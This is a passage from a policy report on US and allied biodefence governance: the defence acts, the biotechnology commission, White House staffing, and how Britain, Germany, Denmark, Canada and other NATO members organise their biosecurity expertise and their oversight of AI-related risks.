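| Research and engineering office | Early science and prototypes | Briefing Congress on shelf-stable blood |
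| DARPA | High-risk research | The blood project itself |
| Chemical and Biological Defense Program | Protection of troops | A project on AI and disease surveillance |
| DTRA | Defence science and threat reduction abroad | Help for partner countries' laboratories |
| Intelligence agencies | Judging what other states can do and intend | The annual threat assessment |
| Army Corps of Engineers' research centre | Engineering, risk and resilience | NATO's workshop in Cartagena |
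| National Defense University | Teaching officers and studying policy | Essays on AI and the Biological Weapons Convention |
| National laboratories | Research, testing and technical advice | Los Alamos's pilot study of novices |

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program shares its surveillance project with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists cites the project as a sign of official interest in using AI to spot biological threats earlier.

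The national laboratories in the table belong to the Department of Energy. They have secure buildings, powerful computers and staff with security clearances, so they can test ideas that a university could not. Participants in the Livermore workshop of March 2026 thought the laboratories were unusually good at connecting government, industry and science. Livermore is one of those laboratories, which may have influenced the discussion, but few other institutions can work with both secret intelligence and commercial AI.

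The National Defense University can influence the Pentagon, but the Pentagon does not have to follow its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the weapons convention, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) point out that an AI system trained to find suspicious patterns in health data could also help an attacker learn which patterns it misses. They recommend war games in which one team tries to evade detection. The essay carries a disclaimer that the views are the writers' own. The university probably has more influence through the officers it teaches than through essays like this one.

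### From a warning to a purchase

A warning might come from an intelligence agency that sees a foreign laboratory buying unusual equipment, or from a national laboratory that finds a gap in a detector. Whoever first holds the information decides how widely to share it. Specialists in chemical and biological defence then judge whether troops need new protection. If so, DARPA or DTRA can pay for research, and acquisition officials can buy what works. When the danger also affects civilians, the White House has to bring in the departments responsible for health, agriculture and homeland security.

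The warning can stall at any of these handovers. Industry experts at Livermore said that secrecy rules keep companies from getting the data they need to improve a countermeasure through repeated testing. Companies also wanted evidence of steady government demand before investing heavily, and recommended that Congress commit money for several years at a time.

Buchanan and colleagues report that many disease surveillance methods failed because decision makers did not know what to do with the data or who was responsible for responding. Participants suggested a White House office modelled on the Office of the National Cyber Director. Most wanted it to control budgets so that it could enforce its decisions. Others doubted that central budget control would resolve the competition between preparing for natural outbreaks and preparing for deliberate attacks, and feared it might weaken biodefence.

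Congress often proposes new policy. Its main tool is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. A separate law has to provide the money, so an office created by the NDAA may struggle to pay its staff.

In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a Biotechnology Management Office, led by a senior official with experience of biotechnology, while the House committee's bill had no direct equivalent, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). Negotiators kept the office in the final defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December. The Senate bill would also have given the Defense Threat Reduction Agency power to coordinate biodefence with allies, which would matter more directly to NATO than the office.

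### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) has driven much of this legislation. Congress created it in the defence act for fiscal 2022 to study how biotechnology affects national security and recommend what the government should do. The commission is temporary and advisory. It can draft proposals and lobby for them, but it cannot direct agencies.

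Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* lists the commission's members as two senators and two members of the House, divided between the parties, and seven people from industry, universities and government. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, is the chair, and Michelle Rozo is vice chair. The other members include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon official. Because serving politicians sit on the commission, its proposals can get into bills quickly, but some members come from the industry that would gain from its spending plans.

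The commission published its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. It warned that the United States was close to falling behind China and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. It also proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office to centralise federal policy. A bill introduced in both chambers would place that office in the Executive Office of the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

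The commission wanted the Pentagon to agree ethical principles for military biotechnology and to promise in advance to buy some biologically manufactured products. Such a promise can help a company borrow money for a factory before its first sale. The commission also wanted the government to work with allies on market access and preventing misuse.

The commission's main proposal for AI was a "Web of Biological Data", a shared resource that the Department of Energy would build with $700 million over five years. Biological AI models need large numbers of reliable measurements, but many laboratories record theirs in ways that other researchers cannot easily use. The American Institute of Physics reports that the commission also sought $1.2 billion for biotechnology centres in the national laboratories and $800 million for a network of manufacturing facilities.

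Specialists at Livermore argued for concentrating on data because they expected advanced AI models to become widespread while well-described experimental data remained scarce, giving its owners a lasting advantage. This scarcity also helps security, since a hostile group would find it hard to train a good model without the data. A national database would need to help honest researchers without making the data easy for hostile groups to obtain.

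The commission tracks action on its recommendations. By 1 May 2026, according to NSCEB (2026), 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law and Congress had taken some action on 35 recommendations. A month earlier, the commission had counted nine recommendations on which the White House had acted.

But the commission's count includes provisions that follow its advice only "in part", and gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a new office. Participants at Livermore praised the commission for making officials pay attention to China, but questioned the low level of implementation and the commission's future. Both judgements can be right, because Congress has passed many of the commission's ideas into law, while the staff, money and products that should follow take longer.

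### What the 2026 defence act requires

*Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025), a National Defense University analysis, reports that the fiscal 2026 act contains 17 new biotechnology provisions. The Biotechnology Management Office reports to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second most senior official. This should help it settle disputes between the research and acquisition offices, which would be harder for an office inside either one.

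The act also requires a department-wide biotechnology strategy that covers manufacturing capacity, supply chains, training and the use of biotechnology in war games. War games are an easy way to find out whether commanders understand a technology. For instance, a commander who has to fight a simulated campaign with half the unit ill will quickly learn which medical supplies are missing.

On intelligence, the act provides for senior officials responsible for biotechnology and for more sharing of information about foreign threats and advances. If these officials do their jobs well, people with a warning will at least know whom to contact. The officials will still depend on intelligence agencies being willing to share secrets with scientists and engineers.

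The act calls for guidelines on the ethical development and use of biotechnology. These could turn NATO's six principles, which the United States has already agreed to, into instructions for particular officials. For example, they could specify who approves an experiment and what happens after a soldier refuses an enhancement. The requirement itself does not set any of these rules.

Clear guidelines would also reassure other countries. Giordano recommends that plans for deterrence include biotechnology "in both offensive and defensive domains". He does not propose biological weapons, and some offensive uses could be lawful, such as powering an attacking aircraft with biologically made fuel. But a suspicious government might think the phrase includes biological weapons. The Pentagon could reduce the ambiguity by stating which uses it rules out.

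The act aims to have the Pentagon organise its biological data so that AI can analyse them, and protect them from adversaries. An earlier summary by the House Armed Services Committee described a duty to set requirements for "effective and responsible use" of such data. Standard formats make a dataset more useful to Pentagon scientists, but also to anyone who steals it. Giordano therefore recommends treating biological data as part of military cybersecurity, with strict limits on who can open each dataset.

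Much of the rest promotes industry. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists support for biological manufacturing and a rule that military requirements must allow for biologically based products. The rule matters because an old specification may name a material rather than the performance the army needs. If a specification requires a petroleum-based lubricant, a supplier cannot offer one made by yeast, even if it works better. The act also restricts purchases from certain biotechnology companies with links to rival states.

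### The 2027 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next act on 8 December 2026, after the House had passed its version in July. The text still needed final votes and the president's signature.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes prizes for biotechnology research and a pilot programme for biological manufacturing that forces can take abroad. Units might one day make some of their own supplies instead of waiting for a convoy. It would also give the Pentagon's research security programme a permanent basis in law.

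A further pilot programme covers cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that scientists specify over the internet. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), the House committee wanted at least one of these laboratories to specialise in biotechnology. Cloud laboratories let small teams use equipment they could not afford to buy, and they remove some of the need for practical skill, including for users who intend harm. The Pentagon could use the pilot to test how an operator should check its customers and recognise a suspicious series of experiments.

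The Senate committee's version from June dealt more directly with AI. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) describes a section that would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar it from buying models inconsistent with that framework. Another section would stop certain organisations that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive information on synthetic biology to foreign entities of concern.

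A purchasing ban is a practical way to influence AI companies, because it needs no new regulator and the Pentagon is a customer they want. But the framework would have to be demanding, or companies would meet it without changing anything. The ban also would not bind developers who do not sell to the Pentagon. In July 2026 OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the protections American companies build in.

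Both committees also asked for better information about China. The House committee wanted biotechnology added to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, and the Senate committee asked for a briefing comparing the ability of the United States and China to develop and sell biotechnology. These requests cost little and may correct weak assumptions about how far ahead China is, on which much of the case for spending more depends.

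### The 2023 review and what remains of it

The Pentagon published its first Biodefense Posture Review in August 2023, after COVID-19 showed how badly an outbreak could disrupt the armed forces. The review treated natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as parts of one problem. It created a Biodefense Council, under the Pentagon's head of acquisition, to coordinate offices that had often worked separately.

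Participants at Livermore said that the review and the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy, which covers the whole government, remained in force. It is unclear whether the council, which was meant to defend against biological threats, still meets. The new Biotechnology Management Office overlaps with the council in places, but it exists to develop and buy biotechnology, and doing that well will not automatically provide the same defence.

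The review is also ageing. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) recommends that the Pentagon update it, paying particular attention to Russia in Europe and China in the Indo-Pacific. An update could also consider the newer evidence on AI.

### Cuts and repairs at the White House

In their account of the Livermore workshop, Buchanan and colleagues write that the United States had stood down several national biosecurity institutions and the White House's central coordinating function. They add that many experts saw the country as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

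According to the same workshop summary, participants also agreed that the Trump administration had "largely stayed the course" on biodefence strategy. The two findings are compatible, because a strategy can remain in force after the people carrying it out have left. Neither the National Security Strategy nor the National Defense Strategy of 2025 mentions biological threats, which participants took as a sign that the administration accepted the existing biodefence plans. That reading is generous, since the omission could equally mean that the subject had lost its priority.

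According to an August 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security under President Biden. After Trump returned to office, at times nobody there worked on it full-time. The report says his administration removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office, closed a health security unit in the National Security Council, and broke up the parts of the homeland security department and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

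The account relies heavily on anonymous former officials, some of whom may resent the changes. But Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* (2025) had already reported that no senior official for biosecurity or biodefence remained there. The White House did not address questions about staffing, but an official said that its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that the Biden-era policy had been inadequate despite the large team behind it.

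Robert O'Brien, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term, also defends the administration. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, he blames Biden for leaving the country unprepared. He points to the nomination of Robert Kadlec, an experienced biodefence official, to a senior post on chemical and biological threats, and to an order on medical supply chains. The Atlantic Council says coordination could improve because the administration moved pandemic work into the National Security Council, where other biodefence staff already sat, but it still thinks the White House has too few people.

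In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter control of dangerous research on microbes. In July 2026 the White House science office approved a policy that replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the government's health preparedness agency. The policy ends federal funding for certain high-risk studies and expands independent review of others. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also sets up an interagency group to follow developments in AI and biology, including research done only on computers. The policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

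Some scientists find the policy vague and fear that it will block legitimate work. It will probably have the most influence on laboratories that depend on federal grants. Trump also wanted a revised policy on screening DNA orders by August 2025. It was more than a year late when the Post reported on it, though a larger staff might have finished it sooner.

By summer 2026 the Trump administration had begun to rebuild its biosecurity capacity. It revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa that spring. OpenAI briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks, and the Pentagon was using AI to study billions of small changes to antibodies to respond faster to new coronavirus variants. But the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending had peaked in 2024 and fallen slightly in the administration's first year, and that the administration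 was proposing further cuts.

Livermore participants saw a long-standing pattern in which attention and money rise after a frightening event, such as the anthrax letters or COVID-19, and fall once the danger seems to pass. They thought successive governments had written broadly similar plans and then failed to carry them out. If they are right, writing another strategy would help less than keeping the same people and budgets in place for ten years.

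### China or weak safeguards?

American specialists disagree about which failure would do more damage. The NSCEB fears that the United States will lose its lead to China. In *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), the commission's leaders wrote that "the United States is losing" and that China was moving faster than they had expected. A country that depends on a rival for medicines, ingredients or equipment could lose them in a crisis. Livermore participants added that American hospitals and companies might come to depend on Chinese drug discoveries as well as factories.

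People who hold this view worry that safety rules will slow American companies down. A large drug maker can pay for lawyers and security staff, but participants warned that the same rules could put a start-up out of business. If its founders then moved abroad, the United States would lose both the technology and any control over it.

Others regard weak safeguards as the greater danger. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving more people abilities that once belonged to state programmes. In their view, winning a race with China would not protect Americans from an accident or attack that used American tools. They propose making the country so good at detecting and surviving an outbreak that an attacker would gain little.

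Some of the disagreement is about what China's progress means. A reading list for the Livermore workshop from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) includes both Kadlec's warnings about secretive, state-linked laboratories and an article by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new weapons programmes. Their argument weakens any claim that a Chinese lead in biotechnology would by itself be a biological weapons threat, but it does not affect the case about supply chains, which would hold even if China never made a weapon.

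Optimists and pessimists also disagreed at Livermore. Optimists complained that biosecurity research usually gets funded out of fear that biology will kill everyone, and one phrase for the mood they wanted instead was "bio-awesome". Pessimists replied that hostile people will certainly misuse new tools, so developers should build in protections before release. Some wanted to ban a few projects, such as mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. The organisers sided with the optimists in their summary and wrote that such optimism should guide the next policy choices.

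The two camps disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Neither opposes faster vaccine production, better disease surveillance or skilled government staff, but they clash when a safeguard slows researchers down. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after researchers complained that the restrictions were too strict. In September a House subcommittee held a hearing on this problem, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026).

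So far Congress has done more to compete with China than to prevent dangerous research. Most of the biotechnology provisions in the two defence acts pay for research, open markets or protect supply chains, and few would stop a dangerous project. That is understandable in a defence budget, and some of the spending will improve protection too. But Congress can support competition without neglecting safeguards, and several safeguards are cheap by Pentagon standards. Thirty White House specialists cost far less than the $137 million that the Senate committee proposed in 2025 for a single Navy biology laboratory.

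## How European allies and Canada organise their expertise

The United States can afford overlapping laboratories, offices and commissions. A smaller NATO member may have one defence laboratory that works on biology, or none, so it matters more who employs the experts and whom they advise. Britain divides the work among many departments under one national strategy. Germany relies on a military medical institute, while Norway and the Netherlands use large research institutes that serve their defence ministries. Most of these bodies have no power over other people's research. Denmark, unusually, has a small agency that can refuse a laboratory permission to hold dangerous material.

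### Britain's shared strategy

In its 2023 *UK Biological Security Strategy*, the UK government promised clear central leadership on natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. HSToday's *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology* reported that one senior official would oversee the strategy until 2030, supported by a new unit in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government.

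The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report, names a lead for each of the strategy's 15 outcomes. The Ministry of Defence leads only one, microbial forensics, which is the work of finding out where a microbe came from and whether somebody altered it. The science ministry leads on responsible innovation, and a counter-proliferation centre leads on preventing biological weapons. The Cabinet Office leads four, including the Biothreats Radar, a tool that 14 departments and agencies use to follow outbreaks. Civilian departments for health, the environment, borders and foreign affairs lead the other eight.

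Senior officials from these departments meet every three months, and each department reports its progress twice a year. The government has also set aside £15 million from a cross-government security fund to address gaps in biological security. This is far less than the £1 billion for a new animal health centre at Weybridge, but it can pay for work that might not be a priority for any single department. For example, one project will collect data on drug-resistant infections from private veterinary laboratories.

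Al Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, praises the strategy's clear language and achievable objectives. By contrast, he criticises American chemical and biological defence specialists for straying into public health and neglecting their original task. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* says the plans give little detail on how separate bodies, including the health security agency and Defence Intelligence, will work together. Both criticisms can be fair. A list of leads settles who is accountable for an outcome, but health and defence bodies still have to work together, because a suspicious sample will probably reach a hospital first and the hospital's staff do not work for the defence ministry.

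The government also assesses its own progress, and reports that it is on track to meet all its commitments for 2028. Some of the achievements it lists are meetings and publications, but others are easier to check. For example, it had planned to extend a rapid test for severe lung infections from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and had reached 18 sites.

The report appeared on 14 July 2026. A week later, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* that Britain had a new prime minister and a new defence secretary. They inherited the strategy and may have different priorities for it.

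### Dstl and its laboratory at Porton Down

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does most of the defence ministry's share of the work. According to the UK government's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl employs about 4,800 people across all fields of defence science and maintains Britain's own capability in chemical and biological defence. Much of this work is done at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where Dstl scientists identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning.

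Dstl leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of military and civilian laboratories. Weller, a Dstl scientist and the consortium's technical authority, describes it in *Invisible Challenges, Visible Action* (2025) as a capability that covers human, animal and environmental health together. The consortium has installed its first shared software tool in every member laboratory and drafted common rules for handling samples. The rules matter because a sample may later serve as evidence, and a government accused of an attack will look for gaps in the record of who handled it. The consortium expects to begin limited operations in 2027.

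Dstl will also get a new laboratory for research on protection against biological threats. It will probably cost less than the £580 million given in the government's progress report. UK Defence Journal's *New Porton Down lab to counter biological threats*, which draws on the defence ministry's investment plan of June 2026, describes that sum as Dstl's whole infrastructure budget for four years, including the laboratory. The UK government's *DIP Four Page Summary* also calls the laboratory part of a wider programme.

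Dstl decides which outside ideas get defence money and can end research that it runs or funds, but it cannot order a university or company to stop a project. The UK government's *Competition Document* for a Dstl-funded contest in engineering biology, roughly the British term for synthetic biology, asked for proposals on materials, energy and sensing. It warned applicants that the US defence department would be able to read their proposals. This might help an applicant gain an American customer, but a start-up would have to trust both governments with any valuable secret it submitted.

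### What the 2025 defence review asked for

A former NATO secretary general, a retired general and a foreign policy expert led Britain's 2025 defence review as external reviewers. They received more than 8,000 responses, and the government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. Their report, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK government, 2025), says that engineering biology could improve military medicine and produce new explosives, but could also cause "enormous harm" through new pathogens.

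The reviewers wanted the ministry to do less research itself and to concentrate on subjects where Britain must own the skills. They listed four such subjects, including counter-terrorism technology and unusual weapons, and called chemical and biological defence "the essential and urgent activity". Public funding is sensible here because few private companies would keep a high-security laboratory running for years in case a government needed it. The reviewers also suggested that other departments might help pay for Porton Down, since its work is useful beyond defence.

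Dstl wrote in its 2024/25 annual report that its expertise had shaped about 80% of the papers behind the review. The ministry has few other sources of such advice, but the scientists who supplied the evidence stood to benefit from the review's conclusion.

The reviewers asked for two new organisations by December 2025, one for early research and one for buying commercial inventions. The buying organisation, UK Defence Innovation, now exists and has £400 million a year. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, a minister said the research organisation would grow out of Dstl and the ministry's science staff, but officials were still designing it. In June 2026 the investment plan still gave the research role to Dstl. It also placed Dstl and UK Defence Innovation under a single director general, and EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area*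 reported the first appointment to that post in October. The new government has therefore kept at least this part of its predecessor's plan.

Putting one director in charge of both could help a good detector move from the laboratory to the army. But commercial products, which show results sooner, could crowd out slow work on rare pathogens. The investment plan lists engineering biology as a research priority for 2030 to 2035. Dstl will continue its biological defence work in the meantime, but AI models have changed so much since 2025 that 2030 looks late to start prioritising engineering biology.

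Tim Dafforn, chief scientific adviser to the UK Ministry of Defence since July 2025, is a professor of biotechnology who has founded two companies, according to the government's *MOD Chief Scientific Adviser*.

### The science ministry's link to defence

Most British money for engineering biology is civilian, so the defence ministry needs a way to learn what the science ministry is funding and tell it what soldiers might need. For its 2025 conference, NATO listed Aaron Payne of the science ministry as "Defence Integration Lead" for engineering biology. The title suggests a larger role than the other evidence supports. *Biography Aaron Payne* (2025) and a 2026 symposium brochure from Edinburgh Innovations both describe him as responsible for international policy. According to *Biography Eduardo De Francesco* (2025), a colleague builds partnerships between defence and Britain's national technology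 programmes.

The link therefore seems to consist of a few policy officials who put people in touch. This is cheap and useful but depends on those officials staying in their posts. They have no known power to stop a civilian project on security grounds or to make the defence ministry buy anything.

The science ministry also consults a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel of outside experts, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The panel helps develop policy and looks for emerging problems, but its advice does not bind researchers. Much British policy in this area is still guidance, though ministers are considering whether to make some of it law.

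Britain has published a good deal on AI and biology since 2025. The UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (October 2025) set out how chemical and biological weapons might develop, to start a discussion outside government. Britain has also given papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods. The 2026 progress report also describes how an attacker could corrupt the data used to train a biological AI model, or tamper with the machines in an automated laboratory, a danger that gets less attention than chatbots. A vaccine team might then trust a sabotaged design.

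The most direct British offer to NATO is a "Biotechnology Literacy project", planned for the year to July 2027. It would use scenarios to teach the basics to officers and officials who are not biologists. The project could provide some of the education NATO promised in its 2024 strategy.

### Institutes that serve a defence ministry

The other models differ mainly in how close the experts are to the ministry that pays them.

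| Body | Who pays | Whom it mainly serves | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl, Britain | Defence ministry | Armed forces and other departments | Only work it runs or funds |
| Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, Germany | Defence ministry, with foreign ministry money for work abroad | Military doctors, and civilian health authorities in an outbreak | Only its own work |
| FFI, Norway | Mainly the defence ministry | Ministry and armed forces | Only its own work |
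| TNO, Netherlands | Government and commercial clients | Several ministries and industry | Only its own work |
| Royal Higher Institute for Defence, Belgium | Defence ministry | Ministry, universities and companies | It can refuse funding |
| Scientific Advisory Board for Defence, Finland | Defence ministry | Ministry and researchers | It can refuse funding |
| Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, Denmark | Danish state | Laboratories that need a licence | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
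| Defence ethics committee, France | Armed forces ministry | The minister | No |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | Defence department | Armed forces | Only its own work |
| European Defence Agency | Participating EU governments | Their defence ministries | No |

The German institute, in Munich, belongs to the medical service of the armed forces. Its scientists study dangerous microbes, diagnose infections and can take a laboratory to an outbreak. In January 2020 they confirmed Germany's first case of COVID-19, in a civilian. The foreign ministry also pays the institute to help partner countries recognise dangerous diseases. Civilian cases and work abroad give the military scientists regular practice on real infections, which they would not get if they responded only to biological attacks.

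The military connection can put off some academic partners. Dozens of German universities have "civil clauses", rules that commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A university might read its clause as allowing it to work with the Munich institute on a vaccine but not on a detector for combat troops, although both protect people. Bavaria, the institute's home state, banned such clauses in 2024.

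Norway's FFI and the Dutch organisation TNO are research institutes with civilian scientists. FFI works mainly for the Norwegian defence ministry and armed forces, so its staff know what equipment troops have and can see classified requirements. The drawback is that this one customer sets most of its research questions. FFI has published a survey of synthetic biology for military medicine and defence, so outsiders can check at least part of its reasoning.

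TNO has a wider range of clients, including companies and several Dutch ministries, and its research covers health as well as weapons and protection. A TNO scientist who has helped a company develop a sensor may know more about its faults than any official, but the ministry should ask about that connection before taking advice on whether to buy it. The Dutch also connect science and the military through people who work in both. NATO's conference agenda lists Olaf Binsch, who helped lead the session on human enhancement, as both a lieutenant colonel and a senior scientist at TNO.

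Belgium separates testing from research funding. Its Defence Laboratories examine samples and support troops, while the Royal Higher Institute for Defence organises research with universities and companies. Belgium can maintain this arrangement despite its small size because it can draw on a strong civilian biotechnology sector.

Finland's Scientific Advisory Board for Defence connects researchers with the defence ministry and awards grants for studies the ministry might use. The board can consult university specialists in AI or virology without employing them full-time. It cannot store dangerous samples or run tests overnight, so Finland also needs laboratories. The Finnish armed forces and the national public health institute share a centre for biological threats, so the country does not have to build two.

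### Bodies that license, review or object

A 2008 law requires companies, hospitals and universities in Denmark to get a licence before keeping certain dangerous microbes, toxins or related equipment. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, which is part of Denmark's public health institute, not the defence ministry, issues the licences. Applicants must show a legitimate purpose, assess their weak points, write a security plan and name a trained person to take charge of security. Inspectors can visit, and the centre can withdraw a licence.

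The Danish system gives a small group of specialists authority and a record of who holds which materials, so they know whom to call after a theft or an unusual outbreak. They also advise laboratories on how to meet the rules, which gives scientists a reason to contact them before a problem arises. But licensing works best for physical materials that an inspector can find. Someone designing a protein on a laptop may not need any listed material until much later, and may order it from another country.

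France's defence ethics committee has a higher public profile but less power. The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, created it in January 2020 with civilian and military members. In an opinion on enhanced soldiers published that December, the committee accepted research into enhancement so that France would not fall behind other countries, but advised against any enhancement that would weaken a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or make it hard to return to civilian life. It also ruled out genetic modification for enhancement, and Parly summed up the policy as accepting Iron Man's armour but not Spider-Man's mutation.

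The French committee named limits that NATO later left out of its strategy. It has no inspectors, and the minister it advises can ignore it, but a minister who approved a type of enhancement that the committee's published opinion rules out would have to explain why the government had rejected that advice. The opinion protects soldiers from their own armed forces, but it offers little guidance on the misuse of biological design tools, which were much less capable in 2020.

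Canada uses an independent committee to check that its defensive research does not drift towards weapons. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's science agency, studies protection against chemical and biological agents at Suffield in Alberta. Since 1990 the committee has visited the programme and published reports on whether the work is safe and purely defensive. Scientific societies nominate the committee's members.

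The committee can recommend changes but cannot close a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention gives other governments no right to inspect Suffield, so the committee's access offers them more assurance than the department's word alone, though its members are Canadians cleared by their own government. Other allies could easily copy this arrangement. As biodefence work becomes more computational, reviewers would also need someone who can judge what a model was built to do, since they could not learn this from touring a laboratory.

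The European Defence Agency, an EU body, helps defence ministries do research together and has an expert group on CBRN protection and human factors. Governments that want a project agree to pay for it, and other members can stay out. A reluctant government therefore cannot block the rest, whereas in NATO it could. The agency has no authority over national laboratories. The EU and NATO research projects on AI and biology that Haggenmiller proposes would suit this method if a few governments were willing to fund them. Canada, Norway and Britain are outside the EU and would need a separate agreement to take part.

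### Military or civilian lead

Civilian leadership has the advantage in an ordinary outbreak, because hospitals, vets and water companies are likely to notice a new disease before an army does, and people may be more willing to share health data with a doctor than with a defence ministry. Civilian control also makes it harder for a hostile government to portray disease research as weapons work, as Russia has repeatedly done.

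Defence ministries have other strengths. They employ people with security clearances, can send a laboratory abroad, and consider how an enemy might adapt. Britain needed both its health and defence bodies in April 2026, when hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic. The health security agency led the response, and the armed forces parachuted medical staff and supplies onto the remote island of Tristan da Cunha.

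The British division of work seems better than giving the whole subject to either side, as long as someone can settle disputes. The Cabinet Office can call meetings and track promises, but the departments have most of the staff and money. Denmark gives one civilian agency a narrow job and full authority to do it. That would not replace a strategy, but it makes it much clearer who decides.

### What governments keep secret

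Britain publishes its plans in some detail but is less open about their cost. The 2026 investment plan allocates £1.7 billion to "Defence Support and Counter CBRN". According to UK Defence Journal's *UK keeps counter CBRN spending detail under wraps*, when a Conservative MP asked for a breakdown, the minister declined on security grounds to detail the counter-CBRN part. The figure also covers logistics equipment and other projects, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to biological defence.

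A list of the detectors each unit carries could help an attacker, but a figure for total spending on biological defence would reveal far less. Parliament could use that figure to check whether spending matches the "essential and urgent" status that the defence review gave the subject. Secrecy can also waste scientists' time, because a university researcher who cannot learn which problems the ministry has already solved may spend a year solving one of them again.

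Governments sometimes gain from publishing their findings. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands worked together on samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with a lethal toxin. They took the finding to the bodies that oversee the chemical and biological weapons treaties. An accusation made by five governments is harder to dismiss than one made by a single government, especially when several of the five have their own defence laboratories.

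### Standing staff and temporary panels

Work with dangerous microbes needs permanent staff because a government cannot hire a trained team and build a high-security laboratory in the week after an attack. Permanent staff also remember what went wrong in earlier cases. At its second annual meeting, which drew more than 150 people from six countries, the British forensics consortium studied the investigations into the Salisbury poisoning and the American anthrax letters.

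AI changes faster than most standing government laboratories replace their staff, so they also need outside experts. RAND's 2025 workshop in Paris was a temporary panel of such experts. The organisers sent them a questionnaire, then held three sessions with them. The experts favoured "if-then" rules, in which a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a model passes a certain test. They also proposed eight actions, including measuring risk better and forming flexible groups of willing countries. These are good ideas, but the panel had no staff to pursue them after the workshop.

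The British defence review recommends long-term partnerships with a few trusted universities, reviewed every five years, and that defence researchers also hold university posts. A Dstl biologist who spent part of the week in a university department would hear about a new design tool from the people using it. The arrangement would favour the universities already chosen, and reviews every five years might be too infrequent to bring in a new group that had quickly become the best in its field.

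### What small states borrow

Iceland has no army and so no defence laboratory. Several other NATO members have forces too small to justify a full range of biological defence. They can train medics and buy detectors, but they may need an ally to confirm the identity of a rare microbe, judge whether someone engineered it, or supply intelligence about who might have done so. They are also unlikely to have the staff to test the latest AI models themselves.

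Larger allies are willing to help, partly because it gives them influence. Britain intends its new Porton Down laboratory to do research that protects "our NATO allies" as well as itself. According to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, one criterion for a facility to join the network is that other countries depend on it. Allies of similar strength also work together. Britain and the Public Health Agency of Canada have run a computer exercise in spotting genetic engineering, and Britain is discussing biological security with Norway under a wider partnership.

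Countries that depend on an ally's laboratories may face delays when everyone needs help at once, and may not see the evidence behind the results. Suppose a Baltic hospital finds an unusual bacterium and sends a sample to a larger ally. If the ally is dealing with its own outbreak, testing may be delayed. If the ally's analysis relies on secret intelligence, the hospital's government may receive only the conclusion and then have to decide whether to accuse another state. Countries could reduce the first risk by agreeing in advance who gets priority and by arranging a second laboratory. Sending the bacterium's genetic sequence instead of a live sample can also save days, if the hospital can read the sequence accurately.

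The second risk is harder to remove, but even a small country can employ a few people who know enough to question the answer. British officials call this being an "intelligent customer" when they buy technology, and the same skill is useful when relying on science done by others. Two or three good microbiologists and someone who understands biological AI could ask which tests the laboratory ran, how often those tests are wrong and what else might explain the result.

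## Protecting research, biological data and suppliers

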